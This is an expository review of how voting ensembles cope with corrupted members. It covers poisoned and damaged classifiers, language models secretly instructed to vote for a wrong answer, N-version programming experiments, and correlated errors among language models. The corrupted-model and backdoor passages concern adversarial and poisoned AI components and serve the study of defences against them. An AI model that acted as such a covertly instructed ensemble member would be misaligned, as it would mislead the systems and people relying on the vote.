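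In *BRFID* (2026), three contributors each trained 100 decision trees to recognise attacks on a computer network, and all 300 trees voted. Only one contributor used poisoned data (training data altered to make the resulting model misbehave), in which some labels were flipped. With 60% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of that contributor's trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the accuracy of the combined vote never changed by more than 0.02 points.

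This is a good result for voting, but the task was very easy. If the two healthy contributors are also about 99.96% accurate and each group of trees votes roughly as a block, the formula for one hostile member in three gives an error of at most about 0.08%, even with the worst possible third contributor.

### Damaged detectors in a simulated car

*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) reports collisions rather than lost accuracy, which matters in a car only if it changes what the car does. The researchers drove a simulated car behind another vehicle on a short single-lane route. The car used up to three versions of YOLOv5, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them. The researchers damaged a version by changing weights in it at random, and the damage lasted for the whole run. With three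 members, the voter passed on a detection only if two of them gave the same label and nearly the same box.

| Members | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 |
| One damaged | 9 |
| Two healthy | 0 |
| One healthy, one damaged | 6 or 7 |
| Two damaged | 9 |
| Three healthy | 0 |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 |
| One healthy, two damaged | 5 or 7 |
| Three damaged | 8 |

(Where the table gives two numbers, Wen and colleagues tried two combinations of versions.)

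A damaged detector working alone caused a collision in nine runs out of ten, and adding two healthy detectors prevented all of these collisions. With two damaged detectors and one healthy one, the car still crashed in more than half of the runs. The first collision came later, however, on average around frame 270 to 335 of nearly 700, compared with around frame 90 to 120 for a damaged detector alone.

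The pair of one healthy and one damaged detector did surprisingly badly. When the two disagreed, the voter gave no output and the car kept its speed and course. Since the car started each run close behind another vehicle, it often hit that vehicle. The first collision came around frame 65, earlier than with the damaged detector alone, although fewer runs ended in a crash. The system had no safe fallback for when the voter abstained, and a car that slowed down whenever its detectors disagreed might have avoided many of these collisions.

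Wen and colleagues treat the pair as a three-member system in which one member has stopped producing output, so the table also covers this kind of failure. The system had no collisions when the other two members were healthy. But the researchers assumed that the voter detects a stopped member immediately and never fails itself.

Two healthy members and a damaged one completed 20 runs without a collision, ten for each of two combinations, but that is a small sample. If the true chance of a collision were 14% per run, 20 clean runs would still happen about one time in 20. The experiment shows that one damaged detector went from nearly always dangerous to much less dangerous on this route, but not that the risk is low enough for a real car.

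Random damage is also a fairly easy test for a vote. The damaged detectors drew many boxes where there was nothing, but the voter accepts a wrong box only when two detectors draw almost the same one. Damage that made a detector miss the vehicle in front every time but otherwise work well would be more like the blindness in the digit experiment. A detector designed to defeat the vote would go further and match any mistake that a healthy one made.

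Voting benefits less from this in malware detectors, because they have only two classes. *Silent Blindness* covers far more faults than the driving study, injecting them one at a time into single-classifier detectors and ensembles of ten. A fault counts as critical if it makes the detector miss at least five more of every hundred malware samples. For 13 kinds of classifier, each reading four of the processor's activity counters, 1.9% to 36% of faults were critical when the classifier ran alone. In ensembles with equal votes, no faults were critical.

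Ensembles with unequal votes did less well than those with equal votes. Boosting trains members one after another to correct earlier mistakes and gives some of them a larger vote. Across 27 comparisons, equal voting reduced the share of critical faults in 26, while boosting increased it in two. A fault in a member with a large vote can still decide the result, and a fault can also corrupt the stored vote weights.

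### Language models with orders to answer wrongly

A language model can go wrong without any change to its weights, because its behaviour also depends on the text it receives. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), by Liu, Du and colleagues, tests ensembles of language models that each answer the same question and then vote. Each "corrupted" member is an ordinary model with an extra private instruction, and all of these instructions favour the same wrong answer. The instruction is either a confident claim that the wrong answer is right or an order to choose it.

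"Corrupted" describes the instruction a model was given, and models differ in how closely they follow it. In one test, three of five copies of a model received the milder instruction before answering questions about tracking seven objects. With Llama 3.3 70B, the vote was right on 0.8% of the questions. With Llama 4 Scout, it was right on 92.2%, because the corrupted copies often did not follow the instruction.

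The three-member tests mixed a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. The corrupted members received the order. The questions were school mathematics problems and short logic puzzles, and the table shows the share on which the vote was right.

| Corrupted members | Two large, one small | One large, two small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.3% |
| One small | 97.2% | 86.1% |
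| One large | 84.7% | 72.2% |
| One large and one small | 58.3% | 36.1% |
| Both large | 19.4% | – |
| Both small | – | 68.1% |

Each figure is based on 72 questions, so one question changes a score by 1.4 points and small differences are weak evidence. But in both ensembles, corrupting a large member did more harm than corrupting a small one. In the ensemble with two small members, corrupting the large one did nearly as much harm as corrupting both small ones.

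This is probably because corrupting the large model removes the best healthy vote and adds a more reliable wrong one. The large model almost always followed the instruction to answer wrongly. When three of five copies received it, the vote was right on at most 1.2% of the questions in each of six sets. The small model followed it less reliably. With both small members of the three-model ensemble corrupted, the vote was still right on 68.1% of the questions, so on those questions at least one of them must not have given the wrong answer it was told to give.

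The first reason applies to any classifier. Suppose a two-class ensemble has three members that misclassify 1%, 5% and 10% of inputs, and their errors are independent. If the least accurate member is corrupted so that it always votes for the wrong class, the ensemble fails whenever either of the other two is wrong, which is about 6% of the time. If the most accurate member is corrupted instead, the ensemble fails 14.5% of the time. The most accurate member therefore needs the most protection, even though all votes count equally.

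Results for larger ensembles in the same paper match what counting votes would predict quite closely. With five copies of a Mistral model on competition mathematics, the vote was right 82.8% of the time when one copy had the order, 67.5% when two had it and 1.8% when three had it. Two corrupted copies are still a minority of five, but if one healthy copy makes the same mistake as them, the wrong answer gets a majority.

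Liu and colleagues propose a remedy in which the members take turns writing a shared piece of reasoning, so that a healthy member can correct a false step before the answer is complete. With both large models corrupted, this raised accuracy from 19.4% to 68.1%. With one corrupted member of three, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 94.4% when that member was large, but fell from 97.2% to 88.9% when it was small, since even a weak corrupted member now contributed to every answer. The remedy doesn't directly apply to a classifier that outputs only a class, because it has no reasoning to share.

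### Which kinds of corruption have little testing behind them?

One way to compare these experiments is by which of the five kinds of corrupted member, from silent to hostile, each one tested. The work by Chan and colleagues doesn't fit this scale because its faulty data reached all seven members at once.

| Kind of corrupted member | Experiment | Result with a minority corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Wen and colleagues | No collisions in 10 runs |
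| Guessing, or wrong at random | Wen and colleagues; *Silent Blindness*; *BRFID* | No collisions in 20 runs; no critical faults in 13 kinds of equal-vote ensemble; accuracy within 0.02 points |
| Blind to some classes | Kovács and colleagues | Accuracy down by at most 0.16 points |
| Carrying a backdoor | None of these | – |
| Hostile, or nearly so | *The Consensus Trap*; Dhasade and colleagues | Accuracy down by 3 to 18 points with one language model of three corrupted; 51.4% of photographs still right with four members of 17 hostile |

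The rows are approximate. Many of the faults in *Silent Blindness* had no visible effect, but some made a member always give the same verdict, which is a kind of blindness. The corrupted language models are nearly hostile when they obey, but each has a fixed target and can't adjust its vote to a healthy member's mistake.

Dhasade and colleagues come closest to the real worst case because their corrupted members could send any set of probabilities on every input. They trained a neural network to combine the members' outputs and withstand such attacks. With four of the 17 members corrupted, the ensemble still classified 51.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 77.5% of news articles correctly under the worst of five attacks. The healthy members often disagreed, so an ensemble of strong, similar models would probably do better.

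The evidence is therefore strongest for the mildest corruption. None of these experiments put a backdoor into one member and measured how often the healthy members outvoted it when the trigger appeared. None placed a fully hostile member in an ensemble of three or five image classifiers, the size a car might carry, and tested the ensemble on difficult images. The formulas predict that such a member would do the most harm on those images. Most of the tests used clear digits, familiar benchmark images or a short drive on one road.

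## Do programs written separately fail separately?

The formulas that predict large gains from voting assume that errors are independent. The designers of N-version programs hoped to make errors independent by having the programmers work separately. The best-known test of this approach used ordinary programs, which are easier to study than trained models because a tester can determine the right answer for any input.

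### One specification, 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote the same program separately. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and signal the launch of an interceptor if it decided they came from a threat. The decision depended on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of reflections would fit inside a circle of a given radius. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a complete version in Pascal. They could use textbooks but were told not to discuss the project with one another.

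Knight and Leveson tried to remove the obvious sources of shared failure. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so they rewrote it. They supplied a function for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like mistakes. Each program also had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Every program got a different 200, because a common set would have filtered out the same mistakes from all of them.

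They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each case produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a program failed the case if it got any of them wrong or crashed. Each case represented an unusual event on the radar, and if such events came every ten minutes, a million of them would amount to about 20 years of use.

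The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more of the 27 programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. They multiplied the programs' success rates to get the probability that none fails on a given input, added the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracted the total from 1. For a million inputs, this gives about 127 coincidences, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was ten times as high, 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard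 deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some groups of programs shared many more of their failures than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two of the California programs failed on all 71. By Machida's measure, the overlap between the Virginia program and either of those two was 100%. A vote among the three would have failed on at least those 71 inputs, so it could not have been more reliable than the Virginia program alone.

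Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved more than one program. One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The programmers had not thought through the geometry, and the specification was not to blame.

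Voting still helped a great deal on average. A few years later, Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gave average failure rates of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three. That is about 700 failures per million inputs for a single program and 40 for a vote. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million inputs. Reliability also varied widely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that some of the voting trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

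### Was it a fair test?

The critics were mainly Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise and that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' own published experiments. The 200 test cases were an entry requirement, on top of whatever testing the students had done themselves. Knight and Leveson also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. This is plausible, because a tester who misunderstands the geometry the same way the programmer did won't think to test for the mistake.

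The critics also considered the task too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, while one of their own specifications, for a flight-control program, was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it described what the program should do, not how to do it. The longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which pushes programmers towards the same design. As for isolation, some programmers were 3,000 miles apart, and all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

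Knight and Leveson counted a trio as having failed whenever two of its programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph objected that a vote gives a wrong result only when the errors are similar. This distinction is important for a system with a safe fallback, because two different wrong answers lead it to abstain. But it made no difference here. A later analysis voted on each of the 241 results separately and got the same outcome. Since each result is a yes or a no, a trio that fails such a vote must contain two programs with the same wrong answer.

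The critics' strongest evidence seemed to be their own flight-control experiment, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson pointed out that a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, not on whether their faults are identical. Two quite different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the critics had not published a test of whether failures coincided.

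A later NASA project produced 20 programs with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and they did not fail independently either. The averages in the reply imply that three of these programs voting together failed about 30 times less often than one alone, but *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports an unbiased estimate of only four times.

Bishop's review partly supports the critics on quality. In a flight-control experiment with a stricter process, the average trio was about 13 times as reliable as a single program after the first acceptance test. After a second test, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Better development leaves fewer faults to share, so it is more likely that only one program in a vote is wrong. Bishop still concludes that nobody can assume programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson had claimed little more than that. They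 limited their result to one task and did not say that N-version programming never works.

### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work doesn't produce separate failures. They considered all the programs that programmers might write from a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that would fail on input x. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

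Now pick two programs at random, with no connection between their authors. On a particular input x, they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second can't be negative, so two programs from this population will on average fail together at least as often as predicted. The prediction is exact only if every input is equally difficult, and this is hardly ever true of a real task.

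Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that each program fails on these half the time, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of inputs. But both programs fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times the rate under independence. After one program has failed, the probability that the other fails too rises from 0.5% to 50%, because the first failure shows that the input is difficult.

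Here, three programs voting by majority fail as often as one. On an input of difficulty θ, the trio fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, the same formula as for independent errors. At θ = 1/2 this equals 1/2, so the trio also fails on 0.5% of inputs. The table below varies only how concentrated the difficulty is, keeping a single program's failure rate at 0.5%.

| Share of inputs that are difficult | θ on those inputs | Two programs both fail | A vote of three fails |
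|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.005 | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 0.56% |

In the last row, most programs fail on the difficult inputs, so the vote is worse than a single program. Adding voters makes it worse still, because a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on any input where θ is above 1/2. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does no harm on average as long as θ never exceeds 1/2, though it may take many more programs than expected. In one of their examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but it takes 17 because some inputs are more difficult than others.

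The same reasoning undermines the earlier argument that five members protect against a hostile one. With one hostile member, the ensemble fails when at least two of the four healthy members are wrong. If each healthy member is wrong on 0.5% of inputs and their errors are independent, this happens on about 0.015% of inputs. But if all their errors fall on the same 1% of inputs, where each has an even chance of being wrong, at least two are wrong on 11/16 of those inputs. The ensemble then fails on about 0.69% of all inputs, more often than a single healthy member.

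Programs can fail together even when the problem is easy and their programmers share no misunderstanding. Bishop attributes some of these failures to error masking. For example, a program might raise an alarm if any one of several conditions is true, but miscalculate one of them. The mistake can affect the output only when all the other conditions are false, since otherwise the alarm is correct anyway. If the others are all false on one input in 100, two programs whose internal mistakes are independent will fail together 100 times as often as multiplying their visible failure rates would predict. The launch-interceptor task contains many steps of this kind, so Bishop thinks it could be something of a worst case. However, tasks with little scope for masking still produced shared failures.

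Eckhardt and Lee's model explains the pattern but doesn't give a designer a number to use. Measuring θ for a new task would require many separately written programs, but a project can usually afford only two or three. The formula also describes an average over all the pairs that could have been written, so a particular pair may share every failure or none.

### Different methods as well as different people

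In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the programs differ only because different people happened to write them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a project makes the teams work in different ways, for example with different languages or testing methods. An input that is difficult for one method may then be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, then

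probability that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, programs written by deliberately different methods can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose half the programs written by method A fail on a certain 1% of inputs, half of those written by method B fail on a different 1%, and no program fails anywhere else. A program written by method A and one written by method B will never fail together, whereas independent failures would coincide on 0.0025% of inputs.

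Bishop gives a measured example from programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. A fault in one program sometimes made an output 1 when it should have been 0, and a fault in a similar part of another program did the reverse, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong at once. Similarly, a model that only misreads 20 as 70 and a model that only misreads 70 as 20 would never both be wrong about the same sign.

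Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A positive covariance is still an improvement if it is smaller than the variance under a single method, and they expected it to be smaller whenever the methods are equally good. If one method is much worse, its extra failures can outweigh the benefit of using different methods.

These results apply most directly to a system that is safe as long as one of its programs is right, such as a reactor that shuts down when either of two programs signals it to. A two-out-of-three vote is less predictable, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best way to spread methods across three programs. Diversity can even make a vote fail more often. For example, suppose there are three groups of difficult inputs, each making up 0.5% of the total. Programs written by method A always fail on the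 first and second groups, those by B on the second and third, and those by C on the first and third. Every program fails on 1% of inputs, and so does a vote among three A programs. But a vote among one program of each kind fails on 1.5%, because two of the three programs fail on every difficult input.

### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Four decades later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and test software. They gave the agents the original specification word for word, using 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 test cases, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on the next million.

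The other 21 programs did not fail independently. At least two failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One very poor program accounts for most of the expected joint failures, which makes the ratio of observed to expected, 3.7, look much better than the ratio of ten in 1986. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

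Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. If the points lie almost in a line, for example, the circle through all three is enormous, while the smallest circle that contains them is as wide as the distance between the two outer points.

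Using a different language or a different agent did not prevent this mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

As shown earlier, three-program votes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. With θ at 0.375 on those inputs, Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts that a trio will fail on them about 32% of the time, little better than the 37.5% for a single program. Voting therefore removed only about a sixth of these shared failures. It removed nearly all the others, most of which came from one poor program that failed on 10,469 inputs.

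That program is the closest thing in the experiment to a corrupted member. It made most of its mistakes alone, so almost any two other programs could outvote it. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, even with the worst program in it. But a trio's result depended on which programs it contained. About 68% of the trios had no failures, and nearly all the rest failed on all 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs had the circle wrong.

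### How much of the expected gain does voting deliver?

Redundancy effectiveness is the share of the expected gain that voting delivers. It was about 66% for the AI-written programs and about 94% for the average figures from 1986. The 1986 result is high because voting among three programs removed 660 of 700 failures per million, even though the remaining 40 were about 40 times the number expected if the programs failed independently.

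*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, the July 2026 study that proposed the measure, found much lower values. It used twelve language models to write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. Single programs passed every remaining test for a problem 88% of the time, voting groups of three 90%, and voting groups of five 91%.

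Effectiveness was 43% for three programs and 44% for five, so adding two programs barely increased the share of the possible gain that was realised. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the two above, because they are based on whole problems solved instead of individual inputs. They can still be used to compare different kinds of diversity within the study.

| How the three programs were chosen | Redundancy effectiveness |
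|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% |
| All with the same style of prompt | 41% |
| With at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models made the biggest difference, but the choice of models also mattered. Groups of three programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures coincided least, reached 59%. Groups of five from one pair of weak models had negative effectiveness, so voting made the results worse. Shared failures were also more common on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

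No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was correct 98% of the time. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. A designer worried only about ordinary mistakes might therefore do better to use the best model alone. But the study did not corrupt any of its models, and a designer who fears tampering can't be sure that the model that did best in testing will still be sound in use.

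## How often do trained models make the same mistake?

A designer who already has three trained models can find out how often they fail together by running them on the same labelled test images and comparing their mistakes, without knowing Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty θ(x). Researchers have made similar comparisons for road signs, simulated street scenes and, more recently, hundreds of language models. The models usually share many more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. It is harder to say how much this harms a vote, because the common measures of shared error quantify different things.

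### Coverage, certainty and the effective number of members

Error overlap, the share of one member's errors on which another is also wrong, compares two members at a time. *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) defines two measures for a whole ensemble. Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one member is right, and certainty is the share on which all of them are right. Suppose three models classify 100 signs. If all three are right on 88 signs and all three are wrong on two, coverage is 98% and certainty is 88%. On the other ten signs, some members are right and others are wrong, so the result depends on the voting rule.

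*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) treats certainty and coverage as limits on what any voting rule can achieve. Certainty is the lower limit, because neither a hard vote nor a soft vote overturns a unanimous right answer. Coverage is the upper limit for a hard vote, which can only output a class that some member named. A soft vote can occasionally exceed this limit. Suppose the right class is "20". If one member gives 50% to "50", 45% to "20" and 5% to "70", and another gives them 5%, 45% and 50%, both name a wrong class, but "20" has the highest average.

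The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten people from one household tells a pollster less than interviewing ten strangers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of members and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two members. ρ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. The formula compares the variance of an average of n correlated errors to the variance of an average of independent errors. If all members have the same error rate q, then ρ = (overlap − q) / (1 − q).

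If ten members each misclassify 5% of inputs and any two share 43% of their errors, the correlation ρ is (0.43 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.4, and the effective number of members is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 2.2. Adding more members of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

| Correlation ρ | Overlap at q = 5% | Effective number of ten members | Limit for a very large ensemble |
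|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 71.5% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The effective number doesn't determine how often a vote fails. Three members with q = 5% and an overlap of 50% have an effective number of about 1.5. As shown earlier, their vote fails on 2.5% of inputs if every shared mistake involves all three members, and on 7.5% if each involves only two.

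The effective number is also a poor measure of the harm a corrupted member can do, because nine healthy members that read a sign correctly will outvote a hostile tenth, however similar the nine are. A low effective number indicates a risk that the healthy members will misread the same signs.

### What do different designs and cameras add?

Machida's 2019 experiment used photographs of 62 kinds of Belgian road sign to compare three ways of getting different answers. The first used three learning algorithms: a convolutional network, a random forest (a large group of decision trees) and a support vector machine, an older method that draws boundaries between classes. The second used three neural networks with different designs. The third gave a single network four versions of each image: unaltered, shifted, rotated and with added noise.

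| Source of diversity | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| None (one convolutional network) | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Three learning algorithms | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Three network designs | 97.5% | 87.3% |
| Four versions of each image | 96.5% | 65.8% |

Every kind of diversity raised coverage by two or three points, but certainty fell by much more. Using different network designs gave the best results on both measures.

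A majority vote would have lost the benefit of the three algorithms' extra coverage. Machida's counts imply that it would have failed on 230 of the 2,520 test signs, compared with 130 for the convolutional network alone. The other two models would have corrected only nine of the network's mistakes and outvoted it on 109 signs that it had read correctly. Machida states that, in general, a vote among three models beats the best one only if that model is wrong alone more often than it is right alone.

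Voting was also less accurate than the best single algorithm on handwritten digits, where Machida calculated 98.07% accuracy for the three algorithms' vote and 98.91% for the best one. Three neural networks of different design were closer in accuracy, and the published counts imply that their vote made 90 mistakes and the best network made 89. Combining different models therefore didn't improve on the best one in either case, even though at least one of the three was right on nearly every digit.

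Altering the image requires no second model, but none of the alterations corrected any of the three mistakes the network made on 45 stop signs. Rotating the images by 20 degrees increased the number of misread stop signs to 31. That is a large rotation for a network trained mostly on upright signs, so a milder alteration might cause fewer errors.

These were small networks by current standards. Nagao and Machida's October 2026 study used modern object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One ensemble ran the same detector on images from up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart on the same car. The other ran up to five detectors of different design on the centre camera's image. Nagao and Machida counted each object separately, so missing a bicycle didn't affect the result for a car correctly detected in the same image.

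| Members | Coverage, extra cameras | Certainty, extra cameras | Coverage, extra designs | Certainty, extra designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 76.7% | 90.4% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 73.9% | 93.2% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 68.7% | 95.6% | 62.8% |

A second detector of a different design added as much coverage as four extra cameras. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the cameras, because it counted only objects visible from the centre, and the outer cameras saw some of these partly hidden or displaced. More versions of the same design added little. Three detectors from the YOLO family covered 86.9% of objects, while three of unrelated design (RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD) covered 94.7%.

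As with the road signs, turning coverage into better results was difficult. Nagao and Machida also scored the combined output with mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The centre camera alone scored 0.522, but a majority vote of all five cameras scored 0.374. They also tried all 35 groups of three from a set of seven detectors. The best group scored 0.571 under a two-out-of-three rule, below the best single detector's 0.588. A group of four reached 0.609 with a looser rule that accepted any object found by at least two of them.

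Neither study trained its ensemble members on different data, although Machida lists this as a possible source of diversity. Developers tend to use all their data to train the best single model. Splitting the data might make the members' errors less similar, but each member would learn from fewer examples.

### How similar are language models?

There is more evidence on language models, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared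 with 12.7% by chance.

This measure differs from error overlap, which doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models give. With more than two classes, both measures matter, because members that are wrong together form a wrong majority only if they vote for the same class. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that designers shouldn't rely on wrong votes being spread across different classes.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested how shared mistakes affect a majority vote. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

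Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. The vote didn't beat the best model, but it beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right on only about 75% of the questions. The vote also gave equal weight to models that were right less than 60% of the time. A designer would be unlikely to choose those models, so an ensemble of the strongest few might do better.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions (the ensemble's coverage), and all of them were right on 31.1%. High coverage is weak evidence of knowledge when there are many models and few classes, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues nonetheless take the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answer but no vote can extract it. High coverage is stronger evidence in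 Nagao and Machida's experiment, where a detector can't easily find a bicycle by luck.

Several studies have calculated how many independent models an ensemble is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

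Eckhardt and Lee explained shared failures in programs by some inputs being harder than others, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the similarity here. Kohli sorted the items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed and found that this explained only 7% of the shortfall in the vote's accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. Difficulty could still explain more, because the items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models. The answer counted as correct was also the one most annotators chose, so if nine models all prefer the second most popular reading of an ambiguous item, that counts as nine errors.

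Adding models made almost no difference. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same three collections of questions as Kohli and found that 32 models were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes. Other definitions of effective size gave values from 2.3 to 6.5 for the same 32 models, so an effective number is meaningful only together with its definition.

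Copies of one model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent models. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Even 40 copies were worth fewer than 1.5 independent models. The copies differed only because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Ten copies of an ordinary image classifier, given the same photograph, would all give the same answer and so be worth exactly one model.

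### Do stronger models overlap more?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. On the leaderboard with 71 models, their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation above average. On the larger leaderboard, the increase is smaller, from about 40% to 45%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

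If this holds generally, a designer who replaces weak members with strong ones would lose some of the diversity that the vote depends on. But part of the effect may come from the questions. Those that a strong model still gets wrong may contain an unusually tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, so better models may choose them more often. Some questions are also defective. In the Colombian benchmark, one of the hardest had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and others depended on a document that the models had not received.

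Accurate models often give the same answer because both are right, so high agreement does not by itself show that they make the same mistakes. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models clustered together when models were grouped by how often they gave the same answer, regardless of who had made them. Their accuracy explains part of this clustering. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

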